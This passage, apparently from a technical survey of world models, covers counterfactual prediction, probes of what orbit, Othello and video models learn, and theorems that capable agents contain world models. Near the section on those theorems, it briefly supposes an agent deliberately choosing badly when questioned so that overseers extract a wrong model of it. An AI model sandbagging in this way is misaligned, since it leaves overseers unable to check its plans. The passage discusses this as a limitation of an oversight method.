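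No experiment can narrow that range by itself, because nobody can run the same situation both with and without a pause. Pearl makes this point about patients, whom doctors cannot test twice. Here the range is narrow enough for the investigator to say that a pause would probably have helped.

In other cases the data say nothing at all about the individual event. *Counterfactual World Models* proves this with a very simple example. Let U be a hidden disturbance that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and let Y(a) be the outcome under action a. In one world

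Y(a) = U and Y(a′) = U

while in another

Y(a) = U and Y(a′) = 1 − U.

Two worlds can produce the same data but differ in what another action would have done. Suppose that in both worlds, each of two actions produces outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. Passive records look the same in both, and so do experiments that set the action at random. But if we take one action and observe 0.9, the other action would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a medical version, in which a randomized trial finds that a treatment has no effect on the survival rate. The treatment may do nothing to anyone, or it may save some patients and kill equally many others. The trial results fit both possibilities, so we can't use them to determine whether a patient who died after taking the treatment would have survived without it.

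A better model would not solve this. Some generative models produce an outcome by drawing random noise and transforming it in a way that can be reversed. We could run such a model backwards to find the noise that corresponds to what happened, then reuse that noise with a different action. This follows Pearl's three steps, but the noise is an artifact of the model. Training makes the model match the distribution of outcomes for each action, but it doesn't determine whether the noise that produces 0.9 under one action produces 0.9 or 0.1 under the other. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that we can relabel the noise separately for each action without changing any prediction that the data could test, so two models can score perfectly on every test of prediction and still give completely different answers about what would have happened.

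### Adding the surprise to the other prediction

The same paper proposes a remedy for physical systems. Let m(s, a) be an ordinary model's prediction of the next state, averaged over the disturbances that might occur. The estimate for the action not taken is

estimated outcome under a′ = observed outcome + m(s, a′) − m(s, a).

We subtract the model's prediction for the action taken from the observed outcome, then add the difference to its prediction for the other action. This method, called residual reuse, needs two predictions from the existing model and no further training. Control engineers have long corrected their models' errors in similar ways.

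For the boat that headed east and drifted 20 meters south, the model predicts 100 meters east for the heading taken and 100 meters north for the alternative. The boat ended up 20 meters south of the first prediction, and applying the same shift to the second gives 80 meters north, which is correct. This works only if the model's predictions are free of confounding. A model trained on the skipper's own records learns that eastward trips drift south and northward trips get a push from behind. Its prediction for the eastward trip therefore matches the outcome, leaving no shift to apply, and its estimate for the alternative is 120 meters north instead of 80.

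Residual reuse relies on the action and the disturbance acting as separate forces. Over a short time h, the state then changes by roughly

h × (effect of the action + effect of the disturbance).

Switching the action changes only the action's term, so it makes the same difference whatever the disturbance was. The action and the disturbance do interact slightly, because a boat that heads north instead of east ends up in different water, where the current may be different. This interaction grows only with h². The paper proves that the typical error (the root mean square over disturbances) is at most 2Ch², where C measures the strength of these second-order effects. The disturbance itself moves the system by an amount proportional to h, so the squared error, as a share of the variance the disturbance causes, shrinks with h². Halving the time step therefore cuts that share to about a quarter.

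No other method that uses the same information can achieve a better rate for all systems of this kind. A user still doesn't know how short the time step has to be, because C depends on the system and can't be determined from ordinary records. If the records show that outcomes are much more spread out under one action than under another, that means the disturbance and the action interact strongly. But an equal spread doesn't rule out a strong interaction. In the example with U and 1 − U, the spreads are equal, yet residual reuse has four times the squared error of predicting the average.

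The researchers tested the method on simulated systems that the models saw only through rendered images. A simulator can rerun an event with the same disturbance and a different action, so the predictions can be compared with the true counterfactual. The score was R², the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, such as joint angles and positions, that the predictions explained. The ordinary models scored 38 to 46 percent on a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm and a container of liquid. The same models with residual reuse scored 86 to 96 percent.

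A reference predictor given the simulator and its complete state, but not the observed outcome, scored only about 50 percent. The researchers had set the disturbances to account for about half the variation, so no predictor without the outcome could do much better. When they swapped the outcomes between events, the method's scores fell to 6 percent or less, which confirms that the improvement came from information about the particular event. On a fifth machine, an underwater vehicle, the method reached 71 to 74 percent with the usual amount of data and needed sixteen times as much to exceed 90 percent.

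Residual reuse also led to better choices. In another test, a planner was given the outcome of one command and had to find the command that would have reached a goal in the same event. With residual reuse, it succeeded in 35 to 69 percent of events, compared with 14 to 23 percent for a planner that had the true simulator but did not use the observed outcome. The residual was also useful for later steps when the fault persisted, but not when a new disturbance occurred at every step.

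Residual reuse fails when a disturbance scales the command. Suppose a motor delivers 90 percent of the commanded movement on average, but a worn one delivers only 50 percent. A command to move 10 meters then moves the machine 5 meters instead of the predicted 9. For a command of 2 meters, residual reuse gives 5 + 1.8 − 9 = −2.2 meters, which is in the wrong direction. The true answer is 1 meter. Shorter time steps don't help, because the interaction between the disturbance and the command is as large as the effects themselves. On the robot hand with this kind of fault, the ordinary models scored 41 to 42 percent, while residual reuse scored at most 11 percent. Some versions of it scored below zero, which is worse than predicting the overall average.

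Residual reuse also fails when objects make contact. When a robot pushes a block, a small disturbance can determine whether the pusher touches the block at all. Even with exact averages from the simulator instead of a learned model, residual reuse scored between −44 and 6 percent on the block's velocity, while ignoring the observed outcome scored 20 to 39 percent. Computer commands seem more like contacts than currents. Whether a deletion destroys live files can depend entirely on whether a folder is a junction, and there is no small residual to carry over from one command to another.

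All of these tests simulated one transition at a time, and the logged actions that the researchers scored were random, so confounding and missing overlap couldn't arise. The paper doesn't test records from operators who knew things that weren't in the log, and leaves them for future work. An investigator of a real incident is likely to have records of that kind.

### Training on pairs that share their luck

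Another approach is to collect the missing information directly by running the same event twice in a simulator, with the same random numbers but different actions. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, train a model on such pairs. The model receives one complete transition (state, action and result) and an alternative action, and learns to predict the alternative's result. They prove that this training recovers the true counterfactual probabilities if there are enough pairs and the model is flexible enough to represent those probabilities. Unlike residual reuse, the method doesn't require the action and the disturbance to act separately, so in principle it can handle contacts and worn motors.

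A model that has seen the actual run can be easier to learn than an ordinary one. In a game with random obstacles, an ordinary model has to learn which obstacles tend to appear, while a model that has seen the run can copy the obstacles and only has to work out what a jump would have changed. Kim and colleagues prove that this is an advantage when the randomness is complicated compared with the effect of the action. In their experiments with simple decision problems, the model that had seen the run became the easier one to learn as the noise grew.

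Pairs of outcomes showing what two different actions would do in the same situation rarely exist outside a simulator. A simulator may also produce each action's outcomes with the right frequencies but be wrong about which outcome of one action goes with which outcome of another. A model trained on its pairs will then learn those incorrect links.

For cases without pairs, Kim and colleagues run a generative model backwards to find the noise. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is exactly right for some system consistent with the data. As explained above, that system may not be the real one. This is enough for their purpose of training an agent by comparing its actions with alternatives under the same noise, because any consistent system gives the right training signal on average, although the signal varies more with some systems than with others. It isn't enough for an investigator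 who wants to know what would have happened in a real incident.

They tried this version on the Dinosaur Game in Google's Chrome browser, where a running dinosaur has to avoid cacti and birds. Agents trained with it collided with 3.8 percent of obstacles, compared with 7.9 percent for agents trained with an ordinary world model. The second figure had a spread of 14 points across the fifteen training runs, so a few bad runs probably account for much of the difference. The edited videos did keep the obstacles much closer to their actual positions. The game is a favorable case because the obstacles appear independently of what the dinosaur does.

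*Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) avoids the problem of finding the noise by considering only videos that the model itself generated. The noise is then known exactly, and the model can replay it with a different action. The replay gives an exact counterfactual about the model's imagined world, which may differ from the real one. To correct this, the paper proposes copying a simulator's state at the moment of the change and rewarding the model for matching what the simulator does next. The paper describes the method but has no experiments yet.

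Some training methods with "counterfactual" in their name don't attempt any of this. In *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) train a model to keep the results of different actions apart even when they look alike, as when a push moves an object hidden behind a screen. Their model succeeded in 74.6 percent of trials on such a pushing task, compared with 65.1 percent for the best competing model. This is useful for choosing the next action, but Zhou and Zhang do not claim to have recovered the causal model behind the data.

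Pairs may be easier to obtain for an agent that works on a computer than for a boat. If investigators have a snapshot of the disk from just before the incident, they can restore it and run the other command. They can't use the snapshot to restore inputs that reached the machine from outside, such as a reply from a remote server or a file a colleague saved at the same moment. If those inputs made no difference, no hidden disturbance remains, and the second run shows what would have happened.

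## Does a model that predicts well contain the underlying rule?

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be next month because he had worked out that planets travel in ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravity gives the same ellipses, but it also lets us calculate the force on the planet, or its path if the Sun were twice as heavy. A list of predicted positions would not show which theory produced it.

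Many rules may fit the records a dynamics model is trained on, but the model could still have learned the right one, and then it might answer questions the records don't cover. Experiments with simulated planets and board games suggest that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a model has learned the right rule. A group of theorems suggests the opposite, at least for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

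### Predicting orbits without the force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals, divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and treated each bin as a symbol, much as a language model treats a word. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol.

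The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems of the same kind. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet stays put when predicting one step ahead, and about a thousand times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To find out whether the network relied on this state, the researchers devised an inductive bias probe. It examines how a network fills the gaps when it learns a new task from a few examples:

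1. Make a small dataset of 100 examples, labeling each with a number calculated from the true state by a simple formula.
2. Train a copy of the network further on those examples, then record its predictions for orbits it has not seen labeled.
3. Repeat this with 100 such datasets, starting from the original network each time.
4. For each pair of orbits, measure how closely the predictions for one match the predictions for the other across all the copies.
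5. Compare the results with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

The probe checks which situations the network treats as alike. It doesn't mark individual predictions as right or wrong, because many formulas fit 100 examples. A network that relied on the Newtonian state would give similar answers for similar states, whichever formula it fit to the examples. This network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

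The researchers also trained the network to predict the force on each planet. They supplied the true force at 1 percent of the recorded moments in our solar system, and the network's predictions for the other moments were poor. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that fit its predictions. Symbolic regression searches through combinations of operations such as addition, multiplication and sines. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

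The oracle for this test predicted each force from the two most similar states with known forces. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so neither the data nor the search method explains the network's failure. But symbolic regression always returns a formula, even if the predictions follow no simple law, so the strange formulas themselves mean little. The five results are evidence that the network had no consistent force law, not that it had learned five different ones.

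Making the task easier did not help. The researchers trained another network only on pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave it two labeled points on every test orbit. Its force predictions yielded a formula in which force shrinks exponentially with distance and does not depend on one of the masses.

The researchers also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions from five orbits and ten force values for each, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions for the remaining points were poor. The test was small, and much stronger models have since replaced these three. The result is also hard to interpret because the models had read about Newton's law in their training text, so they may have known the law but failed to recognize that it applied.

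### Enough of the Othello board

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing tiles on a grid and flipping their opponent's tiles. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, given only as lists of moves. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9 percent of the time. This looks like good evidence that it kept track of the board, since the legal moves depend on where the tiles are.

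For a game with a finite number of positions, the probe gives two scores, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The first measures whether the network treats sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board, and the transformer scored 0.70. The second measures whether it distinguishes sequences that lead to different boards, and the transformer scored 0.62. It was worse at telling boards apart when they allowed the same next moves (0.46) than when they did not (0.63).

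When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often put some tiles in the wrong place, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had previously been trained only to predict moves. It also received the full list of earlier moves at every turn, so it could work out what it needed from that list each time without ever assembling a complete board.

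Training on moves still taught the transformer a good deal that was useful. After further training to judge which player had more tiles, it was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for a transformer that had not first learned to predict moves. Yet the transformer without that earlier training scored at least as well on the probe. Across all the networks, those with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks, but a low score doesn't mean that training on moves taught a network nothing about the board.

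Earlier research on Othello reached a more favorable conclusion. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers found a representation of the board inside a similar network and altered it. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even when it was unlike any board in training. A network can apparently contain a usable representation of the board and still not rely on it consistently when learning something new.

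A network can also learn individual transitions without learning how they relate to each other. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) tests transformers on an artificial world where some transitions are the inverses of others. Networks trained to predict the next state got every transition in their training data right, but at most 0.4 percent of the inverses held out of training. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training made no difference. A network trained on the same paths with a compositional objective instead of next-state prediction got 97 percent of the held-out inverses right, so the data were sufficient and the difference came from the training objective.

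### Newton with two positions, Kepler with a hundred

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit network's failure to its design, including its use of bins. An untrained network treats neighboring bins as unrelated, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. The published network had learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a bin's position from the network's internal representation had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

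Liu and colleagues fixed this by giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. But small errors then grew as the network fed its predictions back in, and the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew off. Vafa and colleagues had also tried numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, numbers gave more accurate predictions than bins for every size of training set.

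But even this network did not calculate forces precisely when it received 100 past positions. The researchers then limited it to two. For a short time step, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration.

The two positions supply everything on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, which depends only on the planet's current position if the star never changes. A network given only two positions therefore has to calculate something very close to the force, whereas a network given a hundred can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

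The researchers used linear probes to see which quantities each network represented. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal values, fitted to match a known quantity.

| | Two past positions | A hundred past positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error in predicted positions | higher | lower |

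The last row matters most for choosing between models. The network that saw a hundred positions predicted more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its greater resistance to noise. If the two positions in the formula above have independent errors of the same size, their combination has an error more than twice as large, whereas errors in a hundred positions largely average out when we fit an ellipse. A developer who picked the model with the lowest prediction error would therefore have discarded the one that represented force more precisely.

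The researchers chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Like SINDy's library of terms, this choice is an assumption that happens to suit the system. It also suited their data because every simulated star had the same mass. We can estimate how fast a planet is moving from two positions, but we need a third to measure its acceleration and so find out how strongly the star is pulling. In the original experiment, the stars' masses varied tenfold, and a network limited to two positions would have had little information about them.

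Later research on the same task also found that a model can become more accurate but less physically consistent. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) added a component that calculates how pairs of bodies move relative to each other. This reduced the average squared error in position from 0.20 to 0.06 squared astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). A real planet's angular momentum stays constant, but the score for its drift in the model's forecasts rose from 0.45 to 0.61.

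### What linear probes leave open

A linear probe can read a quantity from a network's internal values even if the network doesn't use that quantity to make predictions. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) gives an example with DreamerV3, a world model designed for training agents. In six untrained copies with random weights, the researchers found polynomial functions of the internal values whose correlation with a pendulum's energy reached 0.908. Polynomials are more flexible than linear probes.

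The same study therefore used a more demanding test. The researchers looked for a quantity that stayed nearly constant in a trained model's own predictions, as energy does in a frictionless pendulum, and corrected it whenever it drifted during a rollout. Predictions 50 steps ahead improved in every model trained on frictionless motion, while random corrections of the same size usually made them worse. Changing a quantity and seeing how the predictions change gives much better evidence of its role than being able to read it from the model.

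*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) compares the two approaches using simulated objects with hidden physical properties. A probe could sometimes detect a property that had no effect on the model's forecasts, and forecasts could also depend on a property that the probe could not detect.

The evidence from the orbit networks is mainly of the weaker kind. The network with two positions plausibly uses the force it represents, because the task leaves few other ways to predict well. It is less certain that the network with a hundred positions uses the ellipse it represents, since that many positions allow many methods of prediction.

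### When the law changes

Neither of the two main orbit studies tests a model under a changed law. Vafa and colleagues drew their test systems from the same distribution as the training data, and Liu and colleagues kept the star's gravity fixed. They speculate that a network with a force law would do better in radically new situations, but they did not test this.

Even a network that had learned the force at each distance from one star would keep calculating the old force if the star's mass doubled. To calculate the new force, it would also need to have learned that force is proportional to the star's mass, and a training set with only one mass contains no information about that.

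Christou and colleagues doubled the star's mass. They trained their networks to predict forces from 25 labeled points on each ordinary orbit, then applied the networks to the changed orbits without further training. They scored each prediction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The average score fell from 0.54 to 0.41 for the best network and from 0.34 to 0.27 for a plain one. These results come from one training run of each network. The test is also easier than it sounds, because the force points toward the star whatever the star's mass, and the score doesn't measure whether the networks predicted that the force would double.

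Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, explain what a model needs to answer such questions. Suppose the true rule has the form

rate of change = θ × g(state) + h(state)

where θ is a setting such as the strength of gravity. If the designers build this form into the model and training finds the correct g and h, the model can handle a new value of θ without learning anything else, as long as the system stays in states where g and h are correct. Otherwise, as with the unseen basins, more data from the same range of settings can't show what happens outside it.

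In three simulated physical systems, small models with this form built in predicted well in unseen settings, while models of the same size without it did no better than chance. The structured models also failed when the researchers changed a setting whose role had not been built in, with errors between 7 and a billion times larger than usual. They succeeded once the researchers supplied the missing part of the rule.

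### The theorems that capable agents contain world models

The theoretical argument is based on what an agent can do rather than how it was trained. If an agent performs well in enough different circumstances, its choices must reflect how the world works, and an observer should be able to infer the underlying rule from those choices.

Richens and Everitt prove a version of this for agents that cope with changes in their environment. They consider a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis. The agent receives information about what has changed but isn't retrained. Its regret is how far its average result falls short of the best possible. If its regret is zero under a very large set of changes to every relevant variable, then for almost all such problems we can recover the full causal model of everything that affects the result. If the regret is small, we can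 recover an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links and whose error grows in proportion to the regret.

The method finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor should treat a patient whenever the probability of a disease exceeds 50 percent, and we want to infer how common the disease is from the doctor's decisions alone. We ask what the doctor would do if an accident had infected a random fraction q of all patients. If the natural rate is p, the new rate is q + (1 − q)p. A doctor who starts treating everyone once q reaches 37.5 percent must be acting on a natural rate of 20 percent, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The proof uses many such questions to recover the causes of the disease as well.

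Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the argument to agents whose actions do change the environment. They assume a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, with fixed transition probabilities and some route from every state to every other. They also assume that, for every goal made up of up to n steps in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

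To find the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, we offer the agent a choice of two goals. Both require it to take the action in that state a set number of times. It succeeds at one if the result is s′ at most r times, and at the other if the result is s′ more than r times. Its first action reveals which goal it has chosen. As we raise r, a good agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" near the typical number of times that s′ occurs. If it switches at about 30 out of 100, P is about 30 percent. The error of the estimate is at most

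√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if an agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 51 steps, the theorem guarantees an estimate within about 10 percentage points when the true probability is 50 percent. When the true probability is 1 percent, the margin is about 2 points, which is too wide to distinguish that risk from no risk. Richens and colleagues note that such an agent need not have learned about rare transitions. In the earlier example of the thousand hours of files, the overseer had to recognize a risk of one in 60,000. For the theorem to guarantee an error no larger than that, the agent would have to be equally good at goals with about 133,000 steps.

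Agents that care only about the next step don't need a model. They have to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed, so an observer can't recover the probabilities from their choices.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

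*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose its actions partly at random, as long as its success rate is more than half the best possible, and it may see only part of the state. The proof for partly hidden states requires goals that refer to the real state, which the agent may be unable to see. For example, a coding agent's goal would have to be "no live file is lost" rather than "the directory listing looks complete". Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent may not need to know the underlying state.

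These theorems don't contradict the orbit experiments. Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate table of transition probabilities as a world model, so a network that fits ellipses would qualify if it predicted the next position well enough. Vafa and colleagues also require the network to use the same underlying state for new tasks. The theorems also don't apply to the orbit networks, because those networks had no goals and took no actions.

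The theorems also don't show that a model extrapolates. The 2025 result assumes an agent that is already competent throughout a fixed environment, and the recovered probabilities describe only that environment. If an update changes what a command does, the probabilities still describe what it did before. The 2024 result does cover changed environments, but only because it assumes that the agent already performs well in them. Richens and colleagues observe that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, because transition probabilities don't always reveal which of two simultaneous events caused the other. A corollary of the 2024 theorem is that if the training data don't determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee an agent that performs well under all those changes.

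Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. The model would be more accurate for more capable agents. But an overseer would first have to show that the agent meets the theorem's conditions for the commands in question. This requires comparing the agent's success rate with the best possible rate, which depends on the same transition probabilities the overseer is trying to find. An agent that deliberately chose badly when questioned would also break the conditions, and the extracted model could then be wrong about the commands that matter.

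## How do learned physics and video simulators perform outside their training data?

Limiting a network that predicts orbits to two past positions pushed it toward calculating forces. Graph network simulators, which predict how materials such as water and sand move, have a different assumption built in, which is that each bit of material responds only to its surroundings. They have handled scenes far larger than those in their training data, but not different materials. Video models have much less physics built in and learn from much more varied recordings, but they often respond incorrectly when one physical detail changes.

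### How a graph network simulator works

Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, built a simulator for water, sand and a sticky substance they called goop. It represents a material as thousands of particles and predicts each time step as follows:

1. Treat each particle as a node in a graph, and connect any two particles that are closer than a fixed distance.
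2. For each connection, use a small neural network to calculate a message from the particles' relative position and their recent motion.
3. Add up the messages that reach each particle, and use another small network to update the particle's internal description. Repeat the exchange ten times, so that information can travel across up to ten connections.
4. Convert each particle's description into an acceleration.
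5. Calculate the new velocity and position by ordinary arithmetic:

new velocity = old velocity + time step × acceleration

new position = old position + time step × new velocity

The simulator then redraws the connections and repeats the process. All the particles share the same networks, so the simulator learns one interaction rule and applies it everywhere.

Training compares predicted accelerations with true ones, one step at a time. The researchers also added noise to the input velocities, as Liu and colleagues later did with orbits. Moderate noise made single-step predictions less accurate but long rollouts more accurate.

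### Larger scenes made of familiar neighborhoods

One simulator was trained on water falling onto ramps in a small box, then tested in a space with 32 times the area. Water kept flowing in until there were 85,000 particles, 34 times as many as in training. The test ran for 5,000 steps, eight times as long as the training runs. The predicted flow looked realistic, but the researchers judged these large tests by eye.

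A simulated flow can look realistic even when individual particles are in the wrong place. In held-out simulations of the usual size, predicted particle positions were typically off by about a tenth of the container's width in each coordinate. Because splashing water is chaotic, the overall flow may be right despite these errors.

Size mattered so little because the same local rules apply to every particle. A particle in the middle of a large tank has much the same surroundings as one in a small tank, so most neighborhoods in the large tank fall within the training data even though the tank as a whole does not. Each neighborhood is also a separate training example, so one simulation of 2,300 particles over 600 steps supplies about 1.4 million examples.

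Simulators can handle new shapes for the same reason, because a curved wall looks much like many small flat ones up close. *Learning Particle Dynamics Subject to Rigid Body Manipulations Using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simulator that could model liquid pouring from a teapot, a more intricate shape than those it was trained on. In a competing graph network's simulation, the liquid also flowed through the spout, but some particles leaked through the teapot's walls.

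### New materials change every neighborhood

Manoharan, Iqbal and Kumar (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Conditioning for Material Generalization in Graph-Based Simulators*, trained a simulator on one granular material with a friction angle (which governs how steeply the grains can pile up) of 30 degrees and a cohesion (how strongly they stick together) of 0.1 kilopascals. The simulator accurately predicted a larger flow of the same material for 400 steps, but it failed on a material with a friction angle of 42.5 degrees and a cohesion of 1.25 kilopascals. Grains with the same positions and velocities accelerated differently in the new material, and nothing in the simulator's input indicated the change. Locality doesn't help here because the new material changes the correct prediction in every neighborhood.

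The researchers then supplied the two properties as inputs and trained the simulator on as few as 12 short simulations of other materials. It made accurate long rollouts for materials within the new training range and up to 2.5 degrees and 0.25 kilopascals beyond it. The 2020 simulator had also received the friction angle as an input. It predicted materials between 30 and 55 degrees well even when its training data included only materials on either side of that range. The two studies used different simulators and tests, but they suggest that it is easier to predict across a wide gap in the training data than slightly beyond its range.

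In practice, a material's properties may be unknown. The simulator in *Point Cloud Sequence Encoding for Material-conditioned Graph Network Simulators* (Dahlinger, Gyenes and colleagues, 2026) infers them from point clouds, which are sets of points in space such as those a depth camera records. After training in simulation, it made accurate predictions for a real moving scene without further training. This form of system identification works only if the simulator is first given observations of the material moving in a way that reveals the property.

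The behavior of some materials also depends on their past. Sand that has been squeezed can behave differently from sand that hasn't, even if the grains are now moving in the same way. The simulator's input is only a short history of motion, which leaves out part of the sand's state. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) concludes that graph network simulators cannot capture this behavior.

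### Video models that copy the nearest case

A video model receives pixels instead of particles, and has to learn for itself that objects exist and keep moving. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained such models from scratch on simulated videos of simple shapes, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They divided their tests into three kinds:

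- In-distribution tests used new videos with speeds and sizes inside the training range.
- Out-of-distribution tests used speeds or sizes outside that range.
- Combinatorial tests used familiar objects in combinations that the model had not seen.

In the simplest task, a ball moved across the screen at a constant speed. The model saw the first three frames and generated the rest, and a program measured the ball's speed in the generated frames. With 3 million training videos, a model with 310 million parameters had an average error of 0.012 for speeds inside the training range, barely above the measuring program's error of 0.010. For speeds outside the range, its error was 0.427. Larger models and more data steadily improved predictions inside the range but not outside it.

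More varied training data did help with new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues used scenes in which four objects, chosen from eight types, fell and collided with a ball and each other. This gives 70 possible combinations. When they trained their largest model on 6 combinations, people judged 67 percent of its videos of unseen combinations physically implausible. The figure fell to 18 percent with 30 combinations and 10 percent with 60. The number of training videos grew in proportion, so these results don't separate the effect of variety from that of more data. Model size also mattered, since a smaller model trained on the same 60 combinations produced implausible videos 24 percent of the time.

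Several experiments suggest that the models imitated the closest training example instead of applying a physical law. One model learned only from videos of very slow and very fast balls. When given a ball moving at medium speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down to match the training videos. Another model learned from videos of fast balls moving left and right. When given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball turn around, perhaps because the closest training video showed a ball moving left.

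The models also matched new objects to training examples by some features more than others. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 test cases. Tests of other feature pairs showed that color mattered most, followed by size, speed and then shape.

The graph simulator has an advantage with constant motion because its final step adds the predicted acceleration to the existing velocity. If the network predicts no acceleration, the object keeps its speed, whatever that speed is. The video model had to learn this law from examples and learned it only for the speeds in its training data. But the graph network also receives the velocity as an input, so it could still predict the wrong acceleration when the velocity is unfamiliar.

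### Scoring videos in pairs

Today's commercial video models learn from far more footage, and outsiders don't know what it contains. Researchers can still test whether a model responds correctly when one detail changes. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses real images from just before a car or robot arm begins an action. It pairs each image with two prompts that differ in one physical variable, such as whether the car accelerates gently or hard, and leaves the result out of both. The model then generates a video for each prompt.

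The benchmark has 319 such pairs. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges each pair on four points:

- whether the two actions differ as the prompts require
- whether the motions match at first and then diverge as physics predicts
- whether the backgrounds match
- whether the final states differ in the right direction.

None of the nine models scored above 52 percent. Grok Imagine scored 51.7 percent, Veo 3.1 scored 50.9 percent, and the four open models averaged about 28 percent. Each score is the average of the four pass rates, not the share of pairs a model got entirely right. Grok Imagine produced the right difference in final states for only 45.1 percent of pairs. A model that returned the same steady video for both prompts would score 25 percent, because it would pass the background check and fail the other three. The open models scored only slightly higher than this on average, though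 they also failed many of the background checks.

Scoring videos one at a time can hide a model's failure to respond to a changed instruction. A video of a car stopping smoothly in 20 meters may look like a fine answer to both "brake gently" and "brake hard". A planner choosing between the two would need to know whether the model's output changes with the instruction, and only a comparison reveals that. HunyuanVideo 1.5 passed the physics check on 64.4 percent of single videos but only 12.2 percent of pairs. Seedance 2.0 had the highest average on single videos but came third on pairs.

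However, strict inspection of individual videos would have caught most of the bad pairs. The final states were still wrong in 8.3 percent of the 314 cases where both videos passed every check individually. These failures are the most dangerous for a planner because neither video contains an obvious fault.

The models responded best to changes with obvious effects. They got the final difference right in 40.4 percent of pairs that varied force or degree of movement, 14.2 percent that varied surface friction, and 7.4 percent that varied an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models rely on visual cues, since a light object and a heavy one can look identical in the first frame. Subtle differences may also be harder for the judge to see. Overall, the judge agreed with human labels 82 percent of the time, and humans agreed with each other 84 percent of the time.

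In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare generated motion with a physics simulation, so their main measure doesn't rely on a judge. They tested nine open models on 50 scenes of chain reactions, such as falling dominoes. Their score is the area where simulated and generated motion overlap, divided by the total area covered by either. It averaged 0.194 when only the location of the motion counted and 0.043 when the timing had to match too. Exact timing is a strict requirement for a long chain of collisions, but the average was still only 0.104 after they described the whole chain of events in the prompt and stretched the generated videos to fit the simulation's timing.

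They also deleted, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass. Some models generated nearly the same video as before, while others changed motion that should have stayed the same. In an audit of 90 videos, 84 percent of the earliest errors were basic ones, such as objects changing unexpectedly or an event not happening. *Apple-π* (2026) finds that video models generally do worse when the result of one physical law, such as a falling object's speed, becomes the starting point for another.

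A better video model could not solve every such problem, because the picture may not show the physical properties that determine what happens next. *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of scenes that look nearly alike but behave differently, such as a ball hitting a tower of wooden or steel blocks. A model has to be told the missing property, find it by experiment, or report more than one possible outcome.

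### Testing robots inside a video model

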